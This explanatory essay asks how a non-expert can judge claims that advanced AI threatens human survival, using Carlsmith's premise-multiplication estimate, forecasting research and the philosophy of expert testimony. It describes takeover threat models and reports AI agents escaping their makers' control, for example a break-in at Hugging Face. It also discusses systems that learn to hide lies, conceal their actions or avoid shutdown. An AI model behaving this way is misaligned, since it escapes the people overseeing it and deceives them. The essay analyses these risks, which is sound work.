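# Can a non-expert judge whether advanced AI threatens human survival, and what should they do if they cannot?

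## What the claim says and what judging it would take

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will kill everyone or permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about it for decades. It reached a mass audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and said publicly that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*. Experts disagree about the claim almost completely, and most people who listen to them lack the training to judge either side.

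A non-expert following the news in autumn 2026 would have heard two prominent AI researchers disagree within about three weeks. On 9 September, Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, discussed on BBC television the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* quotes him as saying that 10% "seems not an unreasonable estimate to me", though "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". On 1 October, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that LeCun was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Their credentials don't show which of them to believe, because both shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio for the technique that underlies today's AI.

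### Four outcomes under one label

Extinction means that no humans remain alive. Permanent disempowerment means that people live on but can never again decide their own future, because AI systems, or a few people who command them, hold power that nobody can take back. The term existential catastrophe covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment that is equally severe. People in the field also use p(doom), an informal name for someone's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, though speakers differ on which outcome and time span they mean.

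Forecasting surveys define a global catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. With a world population of just over eight billion, that is more than 800 million deaths. A pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity would qualify, but it need not be an existential catastrophe, because the survivors might well rebuild. Conversely, an AI takeover that killed hardly anyone would be an existential catastrophe but would not meet the surveys' definition, which is based on deaths.

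AI could also cause harm from which societies recover. In Infobae's *Quizás nos hubiera convenido no haberla desarrollado nunca* (2026), Hinton predicts an AI "Chernobyl" this year or next, meaning something like a huge blackout or a week without a working financial system, and says people could recover from it. Bengio also distinguishes extinction from lesser harms in The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, where he calls the destruction of humanity "an extreme" and a banking shutdown "still very, very serious". It is consistent to expect smaller harms and reject the claim of extinction by a given date. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus does this in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), where he dismisses extinction by 2030 but grants that AI already does harm and carries many real risks.

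News coverage tends to treat these outcomes as the same. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who long expected a fairly gradual and manageable transition, said in September that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", and that "most people could die". He was describing disempowerment and a global catastrophe, but he appeared under a Semafor headline about extinction, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Similarly, LeCun's "zero concerns" in Forlini's headline refer, in her article, to a series of incidents in which AI agents (programs that take actions on their own) got out of their makers' control, including a July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun also dismisses the risk of extinction, but that is a separate opinion and needs separate reasons.

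Hinton's best-known figure, 10% to 20%, has been reported as the chance of different events. In a television interview that TechSpot dates to 2025, he gave it as the chance that "these things will take over", and Fortune quotes him calling it a "wild guess". *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) gives it as his figure for human extinction within three decades. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) also gives it as the chance of extinction, but with no date. Since people could survive a takeover, the chance that AI takes over and then kills everyone cannot be higher than the chance that it takes over, and might be much lower.

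### What a bare percentage leaves open

Figures like Hinton's are credences. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone who is 90% sure they locked the front door has a credence of 0.9 that they did. Nobody obtained the 10% by counting cases, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, objects to it on that ground. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Hinton more or less concedes this. He says in Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026) that the numbers are meant to convey that the risk is serious, and that nobody knows how serious.

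A credence can still be reasonable without a count behind it, but it has to be about a specific event, and a percentage with no date barely specifies one. Suppose, for the arithmetic, that the danger is the same in every decade. A 10% chance per decade then comes to about 27% over three decades (1 − 0.9³), while 10–20% over three decades comes to roughly 3.5% to 7% per decade. So the figure Hinton accepted on the BBC and the three-decade figure attributed to him sound like the same opinion but differ noticeably. Other numbers of his have no date at all. They range from the 1% in the headline of an interview by Alpañés (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, to the "greater than 50 percent" in *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

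People may also seem to disagree only because they are talking about different periods. Huang has insisted that there is virtually no chance of AI causing extinction by 2030. Hinton's estimate of 10–20%, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, covers "the coming decades", so both could be right. Huang rejects Hinton's figure too, but his remark about 2030 gives no grounds for doing so. People who sound the alarm also use different periods. Coxon spoke of the end of this decade, while Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic who called Coxon "correct", put the chance above 10% within the next ten years, which is about six years longer.

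The conditions matter at least as much. Most of the worry concerns AI systems much more capable than today's, so a credence about the next ten years contains a second credence, about whether anyone will build such systems in that time. If one ignores the risk from weaker systems,

P(catastrophe within ten years) = P(someone builds them within ten years) × P(catastrophe within ten years, given that someone builds them).

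Two people who both put the last term at 20% can reach very different overall estimates. One thinks the systems have an even chance of arriving within ten years and ends up at 10%, while the other gives their arrival in that time a 5% chance and ends up at 1%. They agree about how dangerous the systems would be and disagree only about how soon engineers will build them, though in public they would look like an alarmist and a sceptic. The estimate also depends on how people respond to the risk. Someone who says "10% if the companies carry on as they are" could consistently give a much lower figure after allowing for government intervention, and a warning that people heed may later look like a false alarm.

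### The usual argument

The case for a catastrophe that the machines themselves bring about normally runs through four steps.

1. *Developers build very capable systems.* These systems outdo people at most of what gives people power over the world, such as science, planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. Hinton stresses that a system would not need a body. It could cause chaos "just by talking to people", or design viruses of both the biological and the computer kind.
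2. *The systems pursue goals of their own.* "Goal" implies nothing about consciousness here. A chess program steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent does, and an AI system might in the same sense steer towards some state of the world that nobody chose.
3. *Those goals conflict with human interests.* The argument does not need malice. Almost any large aim is easier to reach with more money, energy and computers, and with nobody able to switch the system off. In Yeni Şafak's *Canadian AI pioneer warns of human extinction threat* Bengio adds that a system might pursue a goal people did give it, by means with terrible side effects.
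4. *People fail to correct the systems or stop them.* They may notice too late, perhaps because the system conceals what it is doing, or they may notice in time and carry on because a rival company or country would not stop.

If all four steps hold, humanity loses control. Extinction takes one more inference, since a system in control might have no reason to kill people or might have some reason to keep them. Someone who firmly rejects any one of the four steps can reject the whole route, so disputes about AI risk are often about a single step. The dispute over the Hugging Face break-in is an example. Bengio thinks the summer's events show AI systems with "their own goals that go against the intentions" of their makers. LeCun says that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blames the "leaky" enclosures their makers put them in. They are arguing about step 2, though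 leaky enclosures would also make step 4 more plausible.

Catastrophe could also come from misuse, in which people turn powerful AI into a weapon. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists help with biological and chemical weapons as an example. Another route is gradual loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another to AI systems, each time for a sensible reason, until they can no longer take back control.

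### Why nobody can check the claim as one checks a bridge

Hardly any of the methods an engineer uses to judge whether a bridge will hold apply to judging whether advanced AI threatens human survival. The engineer can look up the strength of the steel, calculate the load, compare the design with thousands of other bridges, including some that fell down, and then inspect the bridge itself.

The claim is mostly about systems that do not exist yet. MyJoyOnline reports that Hubinger, in the post that gave extinction a chance above 10%, called the risk from existing models "low". He was concerned that the technology might soon become able to improve itself. Tests on existing models bear on that concern only by extrapolation. *If Anyone Builds It* also objects that companies grow existing models without understanding their inner workings, so an inspector has nothing like an engineering drawing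 even for those.

There is also no precedent. "We've never created beings that may soon be smarter than us," Hinton told the BBC. When people compare AI with somewhat similar past cases, their answer depends on which cases they choose. Earlier technologies have not ended humanity, but less capable species have often done badly when a more capable one arrived.

If the claim is true in its strongest form, nobody will be alive to record it. After a permanent disempowerment somebody could, but it would be too late to use the knowledge. The lack of a catastrophe, meanwhile, proves little. Someone who puts extinction at 10% per decade expects to survive any given year with a probability of about 99%, while a complete sceptic puts that probability at 100%, so another year without a catastrophe does little to show which of them is right.

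LeCun would dispute the contrast with engineering. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, the Korean reporter 박 (2026) quotes him as saying in Seoul in October that, with proper safety standards, AI development is safer than building jets. He also said that AI advances gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule over people. Aviation is a fair comparison in one way, since it became safe largely because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers changed their designs. If AI failures start small and grow slowly, developers can learn the same way. Hinton's answer, in Constantin's report, is that "if it takes over, you don't get a second chance". How much the bridge-builder's methods can help therefore depends on whether small failures come first and resemble the large one enough for developers to learn about it from them, which is part of what the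 two men disagree about.

### Three things "judging" can mean

In one sense, judging the claim means knowing whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Nobody is in a position to know this. Hinton says that he doesn't know, and LeCun, though more confident, is also relying on a forecast about machines that nobody has built.

In a second sense, judging means holding a well-founded credence, a probability that is based on reasons and changes with the evidence. Weather forecasters can do this without knowing whether it will rain tomorrow. If it rains on about seven in ten of the days to which they gave a 70% chance of rain, their credences are useful. People without training usually adopt such a credence from others, and two kinds of source come up constantly in the debate about AI.

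A domain expert is someone with specialist knowledge of the subject, but it is hard to say which subject this question belongs to. Knowing how to train a neural network is one kind of expertise, and knowing how governments, armies and markets would respond to a very capable one is another. Marcus argues that Coxon's three years inside the two companies qualify him to report what colleagues think, but that other things he says fall outside his expertise. Specialists also disagree with each other. When The Conversation asked five of them, including Snoswell, whether AI poses an existential risk, three said no.

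A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. One example would be someone with no economics degree who has for years predicted better than most people whether the central bank will raise interest rates in the next few months. It is much less clear whether that accuracy extends to an unprecedented event decades away.

The third sense is knowing enough to choose an action. The usual tool for this is expected value, the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a couple plan an outdoor wedding. A marquee costs £3,000, and rain without one would ruin £10,000 worth of food and equipment. Going without has an expected cost of £10,000 times the chance of rain, so the marquee is worth hiring if that chance is above 30%. If one forecast puts the chance of rain at 40% and another at 80%, the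 couple should hire the marquee even though they don't know whether it will rain or which forecast to trust. If the forecasts are 10% and 60%, one is below 30% and the other above it, so the couple need a better estimate of the chance of rain before they can use this method to decide.

A person can thus fail at the first kind of judging, do poorly at the second and still manage the third. Hinton relies on this when he says that nobody told of a 10% chance of a crash would get on the bus. A passenger who would refuse at 10% would also refuse at 20%, so they don't need to know which figure is right. The bus is an easy case, though, because another will come soon and the passenger loses little by waiting. People also disagree about how much we would lose by slowing AI down or going without it, and the greater that loss, the more the choice depends on the size of the risk, which nobody knows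 how to estimate.

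## Weighing the arguments for oneself

People who don't know which expert to believe can weigh the arguments themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recommend this on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It. They tell readers to compare the arguments on both sides, including the book's own. They treat the question of why experts disagree as secondary, because "the quality of argumentation mostly speaks for itself". They write that many eminent scientists express grave concern, while others dismiss it "without articulating much in the way of counterargument".

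Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to read their argument can be good even though they are advocates who are sure of their case and naturally want people to read it. Someone who starts out thinking "I just don't believe it" may find that they accept most of the argument for catastrophe and doubt only that AI systems would pursue goals nobody gave them. They may be no surer of the answer than before, but they now know which claim they doubt and what news would bear on it.

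### Multiplying the premises

The standard way to do this carefully is to split the argument into premises that together imply the conclusion. The reader estimates how probable the first premise is, then how probable the second is supposing that the first is true, then the third supposing that the first two are true, and so on. Multiplying the results gives the probability that all of them hold. For three premises:

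P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

The formula is a theorem of probability, so any mistake has to come from the choice of premises or from the numbers.

Carlsmith (2021) used the method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on such risks. His argument concerns AI systems that outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science or military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. The table gives his premises in simplified wording.

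| Premise, supposing that the earlier ones hold | Carlsmith's credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
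| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022, about a year after he made the report public, he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. Raising his figure for the difficulty of building safe systems from 40% to 80% would alone be enough to produce a change of that size. When he tried low and high figures for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

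The total is unstable because modest disagreements about each premise can compound into a large one. Six premises at 0.8 each give 26%. At 0.6 each they give 4.7%, and at 0.4 each 0.4%. Someone who says 0.8 finds each step likely and someone who says 0.4 finds each step a bit unlikely, but their totals differ by a factor of 64, since halving six numbers divides their product by 2⁶. Few people could defend 0.6 over 0.8 as the chance that, say, governments would react too late, and the total depends heavily on choices like that.

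### Long chains and vivid stories

Some people think that the method also tends to give estimates that are too low. Yudkowsky's *the multiple stage fallacy* illustrates this with a failed forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, for a combined chance of just under 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on such events, put it at 75%, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*.

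The mistake was probably in the conditional probabilities. Suppose a student has to pass six exams, and a neighbour who knows little about her gives her an 80% chance on each. Multiplying these gives 26%. But if she has passed the first five, she is evidently a good student, and her chance of passing the sixth is perhaps 97%. To estimate a late stage properly, one has to imagine that all the earlier stages have happened and ask what else would then be true. Yudkowsky thinks people rarely adjust their estimates enough, even when they know they should. He adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. Most people are also reluctant to give any single stage 97%, so every extra stage lowers the total.

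In response to the objection, Carlsmith redid his estimate with three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%. Multiplying them again gives about 5%. This is a weak check, as he says himself, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises and had tried to keep his figures consistent. He also conceded that catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises is false. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

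Jeff Kaufman had a personal reason to defend the method, since Yudkowsky had attacked his estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replied that he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided what probability would make him sign up before he built his model. He thinks writing out the steps forces people to consider each one and guards against the usual overoptimism about plans. Fixing the threshold first is a good habit for amateurs too, because it stops them from adjusting the premises until they get the result they want.

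People who leave the steps out tend to make the opposite mistake. Adding details makes a story seem more believable, although each detail can only make it less probable. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. A film about a machine that deceives its makers, escapes and builds weapons feels like one event, but it contains at least three things that might not happen. Carlsmith noticed that his whole picture felt like "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such visions of the future are generally wrong.

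Listing many routes to disaster can also inflate an estimate, as the Effective Altruism Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. Suppose someone thinks of ten independent ways AI could destroy humanity and gives each a 5% chance, because anything lower feels overconfident. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the right figure for each were 1%, the total would be below 10%.

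The estimated risk depends heavily on which outcome is assumed to require a chain of events. Carlsmith asked what must happen for humanity to lose control, while many worried people ask what must go right for humanity to keep it. If six things must go right, each with a probability of 0.8, the chance of losing control is 74%, but if six things must go wrong with the same probabilities, it is 26%. A non-expert can at least estimate the risk both ways and also guess it directly. If the three answers are 5%, 74% and 20%, some of the numbers behind them are wrong, and the premises to reconsider are those on which the two chains conflict.

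### What an amateur can check

Some of Carlsmith's premises need no technical knowledge. Whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe is a question of value, on which engineers have no special authority. Anyone can also follow and take a side in the debate over whether very intelligent systems would come to want what is truly good, so that a future under their control would be fine. Carlsmith finds this idea a poor reason for optimism, because a program designed to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent.

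A person who knows some business or history can also say something about incentives and how societies respond to danger. Those responses have been mixed. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and scientists have held back from cloning humans. But Carlsmith notes that the greenhouse effect was first calculated in 1896 and scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem is still getting worse. A retired civil servant may well judge better than a programmer whether governments would contain a series of AI accidents. The programmer is better placed to judge another part of the same premise, which is how good the systems would be at breaking into other computers or hiding what they did.

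The premise about how hard it is to build safe systems is the most technical. Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a useful system that would never seek power in unintended ways under any circumstances. He finds it much harder to say how difficult it would be to build one that doesn't do so in the circumstances it actually encounters. Suppose developers penalise a system in training whenever they catch it lying. It might learn not to lie, or it might learn not to tell lies that people would catch, and the two look the same during training. A layperson can understand this worry in a minute, but they can't check the argument, because they can't say how often each result occurs or whether a particular test would distinguish the two.

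They can, however, leave that number blank. With Carlsmith's other five figures, the total is about 0.13 times the missing number, so it is 1.3% if that number is 10% and just under 12% if it is 90%. Someone who accepted his other figures would know, without knowing any machine learning, that the total was below 13%. This works less well for people who give the other five premises higher probabilities. At 90% each, the upper limit is 59%, which rules out very little.

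CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, takes a similar approach in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*. Its example is a die with a star on one face, no star on two others, and three faces nobody knows about. The probability of rolling a star is therefore at least 1/6 and at most 4/6. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly this kind of ignorance rather than chance, so reporting the lower and upper bounds separately can be more useful than a single percentage. For an amateur, giving both bounds is also more honest about what they haven't been able to check.

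More specific claims are easier to test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises with claims such as that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can run experiments on that today, and an amateur can read the results. Incidents are also evidence. In 2021 Carlsmith described "warning shots", in which early systems lie to people, break out of contained environments or get unauthorised access to resources. This summer's break-in at Hugging Face looks a lot like his description. He also warned that such incidents might become rarer only because more capable systems had learned which behaviour people would catch. That may be true, but a reader who counts every incident as evidence of danger has to count a quiet few years as at least some evidence of safety. Otherwise, nothing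 could ever lower their estimate of the risk.

### Why the estimates differ by factors of thousands

The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that such estimates are too unreliable to be informative and more likely to confuse people than help them. Several of his reasons apply to amateurs in particular.

Even good data may not be enough to estimate the risk of extinction. titotal takes terrorism as a nearly ideal case, since researchers have a list of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and the death tolls follow a clear statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorist attack over the next 50 years. He tells readers not to take the figure seriously, because the pattern holds over a thousandfold range of death tolls and the calculation extends it by a further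 factor of ten million. A slight bend in the curve would change the answer by a factor of a thousand or more. AI has so far caused too few deaths to show even a pattern like that, and any pattern would come from today's systems rather than the more advanced ones in question.

The wording of a question can also affect a person's estimate more than anything they know. titotal cites a survey of 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the researchers mentioned some unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1-in-X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower, although respondents had been given no new facts about AI. People are influenced by the numbers in front of them, so they tend to give answers above 1% when asked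 for a percentage and tiny fractions when lightning is mentioned. Anyone writing down probabilities for six premises can test whether their opinion is stable by expressing the total both as a percentage and as "1 in X". It isn't stable yet if they are comfortable with "5%" but think "1 in 20" sounds absurd.

Modesty can mislead people too. titotal imagines a man called Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. Ed feels that 99% confidence in no eruption would be arrogant, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high. Ignorance about an event is no reason to think it has a one-in-twenty chance. People can disagree about how far this example counts against worries about AI, because Ed could have looked up a figure based on geology, and no such figure exists for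 AI.

### When a convincing argument should not convince

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander doubts that most people should trust their own weighing of arguments on most topics. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* he describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around invented catastrophes. The book seemed obviously right to him. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so obviously right that he felt stupid for having believed the book. The replies to the rebuttals were just as convincing, and this continued for several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks. Many were about as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted each other, so most of them had to be false. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and he now believes the professors even when he hears a brilliant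 argument against them.

He argues that this is correct reasoning, not stubbornness. How much an observation should change someone's credence in a claim depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader would be convinced nine times out of ten whether or not the case was sound. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so being convinced should not change their credence. If sound arguments convince a more skilled reader 60% of the time and unsound ones 20% of the time, the ratio is 3, and being convinced should raise a credence of 5% only to about 14%, even if the reader feels completely certain.

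This contradicts Yudkowsky and Soares, who think readers can see which side argues better. But it doesn't particularly help their opponents, because a reader who can't judge the case for catastrophe can't judge the rebuttals either. Feeling relieved after hearing LeCun is therefore as weak a guide to the risk as feeling alarmed after reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

To some extent, the same attitude would have blocked warnings that turned out to be true. Someone who followed Alexander's rule in 1896 would have ignored the first calculations of the greenhouse effect, and would have accepted them in the 1980s along with the scientists. The rule delays acceptance of a true warning until specialists agree, which is tolerable if there is time to act afterwards but terrible if there isn't. Experts can also be wrong as a group. A law student who commented on the essay had been researching compulsory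 sterilisation in the United States, and found that nearly everyone involved had very convincing arguments for it. When the Supreme Court upheld the practice in *Buck v. Bell*, only one judge dissented. Alexander accepts this. He thinks that people who still take strange arguments seriously are more likely to end up as terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but he is glad that a few exist, because only they can discover that something basic is wrong.

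The rule is also harder to apply to AI, because the most decorated AI researchers contradict each other, whereas Alexander could fall back on a settled professional opinion when he gave up on judging ancient history. Under the rule, amateurs keep the belief they had before they heard the argument, but it doesn't specify what that belief should have been. They will stay near zero if they started from the observation that predictions of the end of the world have always failed, or at 10% if they started from Hinton's estimate.

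Research on people who look things up for themselves partly supports Alexander. In five experiments, Aslett and colleagues (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, 2024) asked people to judge news articles and encouraged some of them to search online first. Searching made people more likely to believe the false articles, mainly when their search engines gave them poor information. An amateur weighing the AI debate should therefore deliberately choose the best representatives of each side rather than rely on whatever comes up.

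Hearing both sides at once may help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) describes experiments with people who held either mainstream or sceptical views on Covid-19 and climate change. They judged disputed factual claims with the help of either a debate between two AI systems or a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer only half the time. Participants judged the claims more accurately with the debate. But the researchers could score these judgments because they knew which claims were true, and nobody yet knows whether AI will destroy humanity.

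If someone consults an AI that can make a strong case for either side, being convinced by it is weak evidence that the side it argued for is right, and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1 even for fairly skilled readers. Knowing that they are dealing with a machine may not protect them. In the experiment reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, participants recognised an AI opponent about three-quarters of the time, and those who thought they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's view, although this is only a correlation.

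Persuasion can also correct mistakes. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* builds on earlier evidence that a personalised, fact-based conversation with an AI substantially and lastingly weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. Amateurs can repeat Alexander's experience with the cranks by asking a chatbot for the best case that AI will kill everyone and then, in a fresh conversation, for the best case that it won't. If each case convinces them while they are reading it, they have learned that their own conviction is a poor guide on this subject.

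### What happened when 22 people tried for eight weeks

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The project followed a forecasting tournament in which AI specialists and skilled generalists had failed to persuade each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the full results, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

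The organisers recruited 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This definition was narrower than Carlsmith's because it excluded a takeover that left people numerous and reasonably prosperous.

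| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, so much of the group's drop was not a concession to the other group. The two groups also understood each other's arguments and could summarise them well, both during the project and in later surveys.

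The sample was small and the organisers had picked people for their strong disagreement, so the study does not show that arguments about AI never change anyone's mind. The concerned participants were recruited through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and through the effective altruism community, a movement in which worry about AI is common. Adversarial collaboration often disappoints in other fields as well. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such collaborations. Asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated.

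Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would shift their estimates the most. Most of the candidate questions would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or roughly 5%. Questions on well-known topics, such as progress in many AI abilities and the near-term effects on the economy, would narrow it less. The small effect is not very surprising, because two people who knew of one question that would settle most of their dispute, and agreed on its likely answer, would already be closer together.

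The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them, though theoretical arguments did not. The incidents of summer 2026 tested that claim, and the dispute between Bengio and LeCun over the Hugging Face break-in suggests that people can interpret a demonstration in opposite ways too.

Different expectations about the long run explained most of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well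 society would respond. Their estimates of the risk of extinction or other severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

These differences came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that they had no choice, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can cite the historical record. Another answered that this doesn't make long arguments any more reliable, and that an argument probably isn't strong enough if it fails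 to persuade people with a good record of prediction. The economist Tyler Cowen distrusts long arguments about AI for much the same reason. But amateurs who apply the second reader's test are relying on other people's reactions to an argument instead of weighing it themselves.

The participants did something similar. For both groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information. Even after weeks of studying the arguments, the participants expected to learn a good deal from how the views of people they trusted changed.

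## Choosing whom to believe when experts disagree

People who can't settle the question by weighing arguments can instead try to work out which expert is more likely to be right. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called this the novice/2-expert problem. Two apparent experts contradict each other, and a novice has to decide which of them deserves more trust without being able to judge the subject itself. Jurors do something similar when two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The jurors didn't see it, but they can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence that could do the same job for intellectual experts:

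1. the arguments they give, and how they answer each other's;
2. how many other experts agree with each of them;
3. how other experts rate them, which includes degrees and prizes;
4. their interests and biases;
5. their track records.

He asked only whether a novice can be justified in trusting one expert more than the other, and called his conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom".

### Whose subject is it?

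Goldman thinks an expert is someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and can use them to answer new questions. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and the opinions of leading people in the field but may draw the wrong conclusions. Thomas Grundmann, in his later essay *Experts*, stresses that knowing more than other people isn't enough. Ptolemy was an expert astronomer in his day, although schoolchildren now know that the Earth goes round the Sun. Franz Gall, who claimed to read people's characters from the shape of their skulls, was never an expert, because nobody can do that competently. If nobody can competently forecast human extinction either, the people who argue about it on television are experts only in Goldman's weaker sense, or only on parts of the question.

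At least four groups have a claim to some part of it.

| Group | What its members know best | What lies outside their field |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | How developers build and train AI systems | How governments, armies and markets would respond |
| Safety researchers | The arguments for catastrophe, and tests for deception and similar behaviour | Much the same, and often also how businesses use AI |
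| Forecasters | Turning scattered evidence into probabilities | Technical detail |
| Social scientists | How institutions handle danger and competition | What very capable systems could do |

A novice can use this division by asking each group about its own part. Hinton's opinion on whether neural networks could outdo people deserves more weight than his opinion on whether governments would react in time. Philosophers call experts who judge questions outside their own field epistemic trespassers, and Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, considers their judgements generally unreliable. But it can be hard to tell who is trespassing. Another philosopher gave the physicist William Happer as an example because he denies that people cause climate change, but Levy points out that climate science itself needs physicists. The borders of a subject as new as AI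 risk are even less clear, and anyone who gives a probability for the whole claim has to judge some questions outside their own field.

### Watching the experts argue

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only specialists can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if outsiders can tell too. For example, only specialists can tell whether a training method removes a model's tendency to deceive, but outsiders can check whether a company has published its safety policy. Experts' arguments consist largely of esoteric statements, so novices can seldom judge a conclusion by checking the reasons for it. Goldman thinks they can sometimes judge the experts indirectly. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps leaving objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. He considers this evidence inconclusive, and warns that quick, smooth answers may come from practice in debating.

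Grundmann gives debate performance no substantial weight, because a quack can perform as well as a real expert. Levy goes further and expects well-prepared debaters to beat genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also good at debating.

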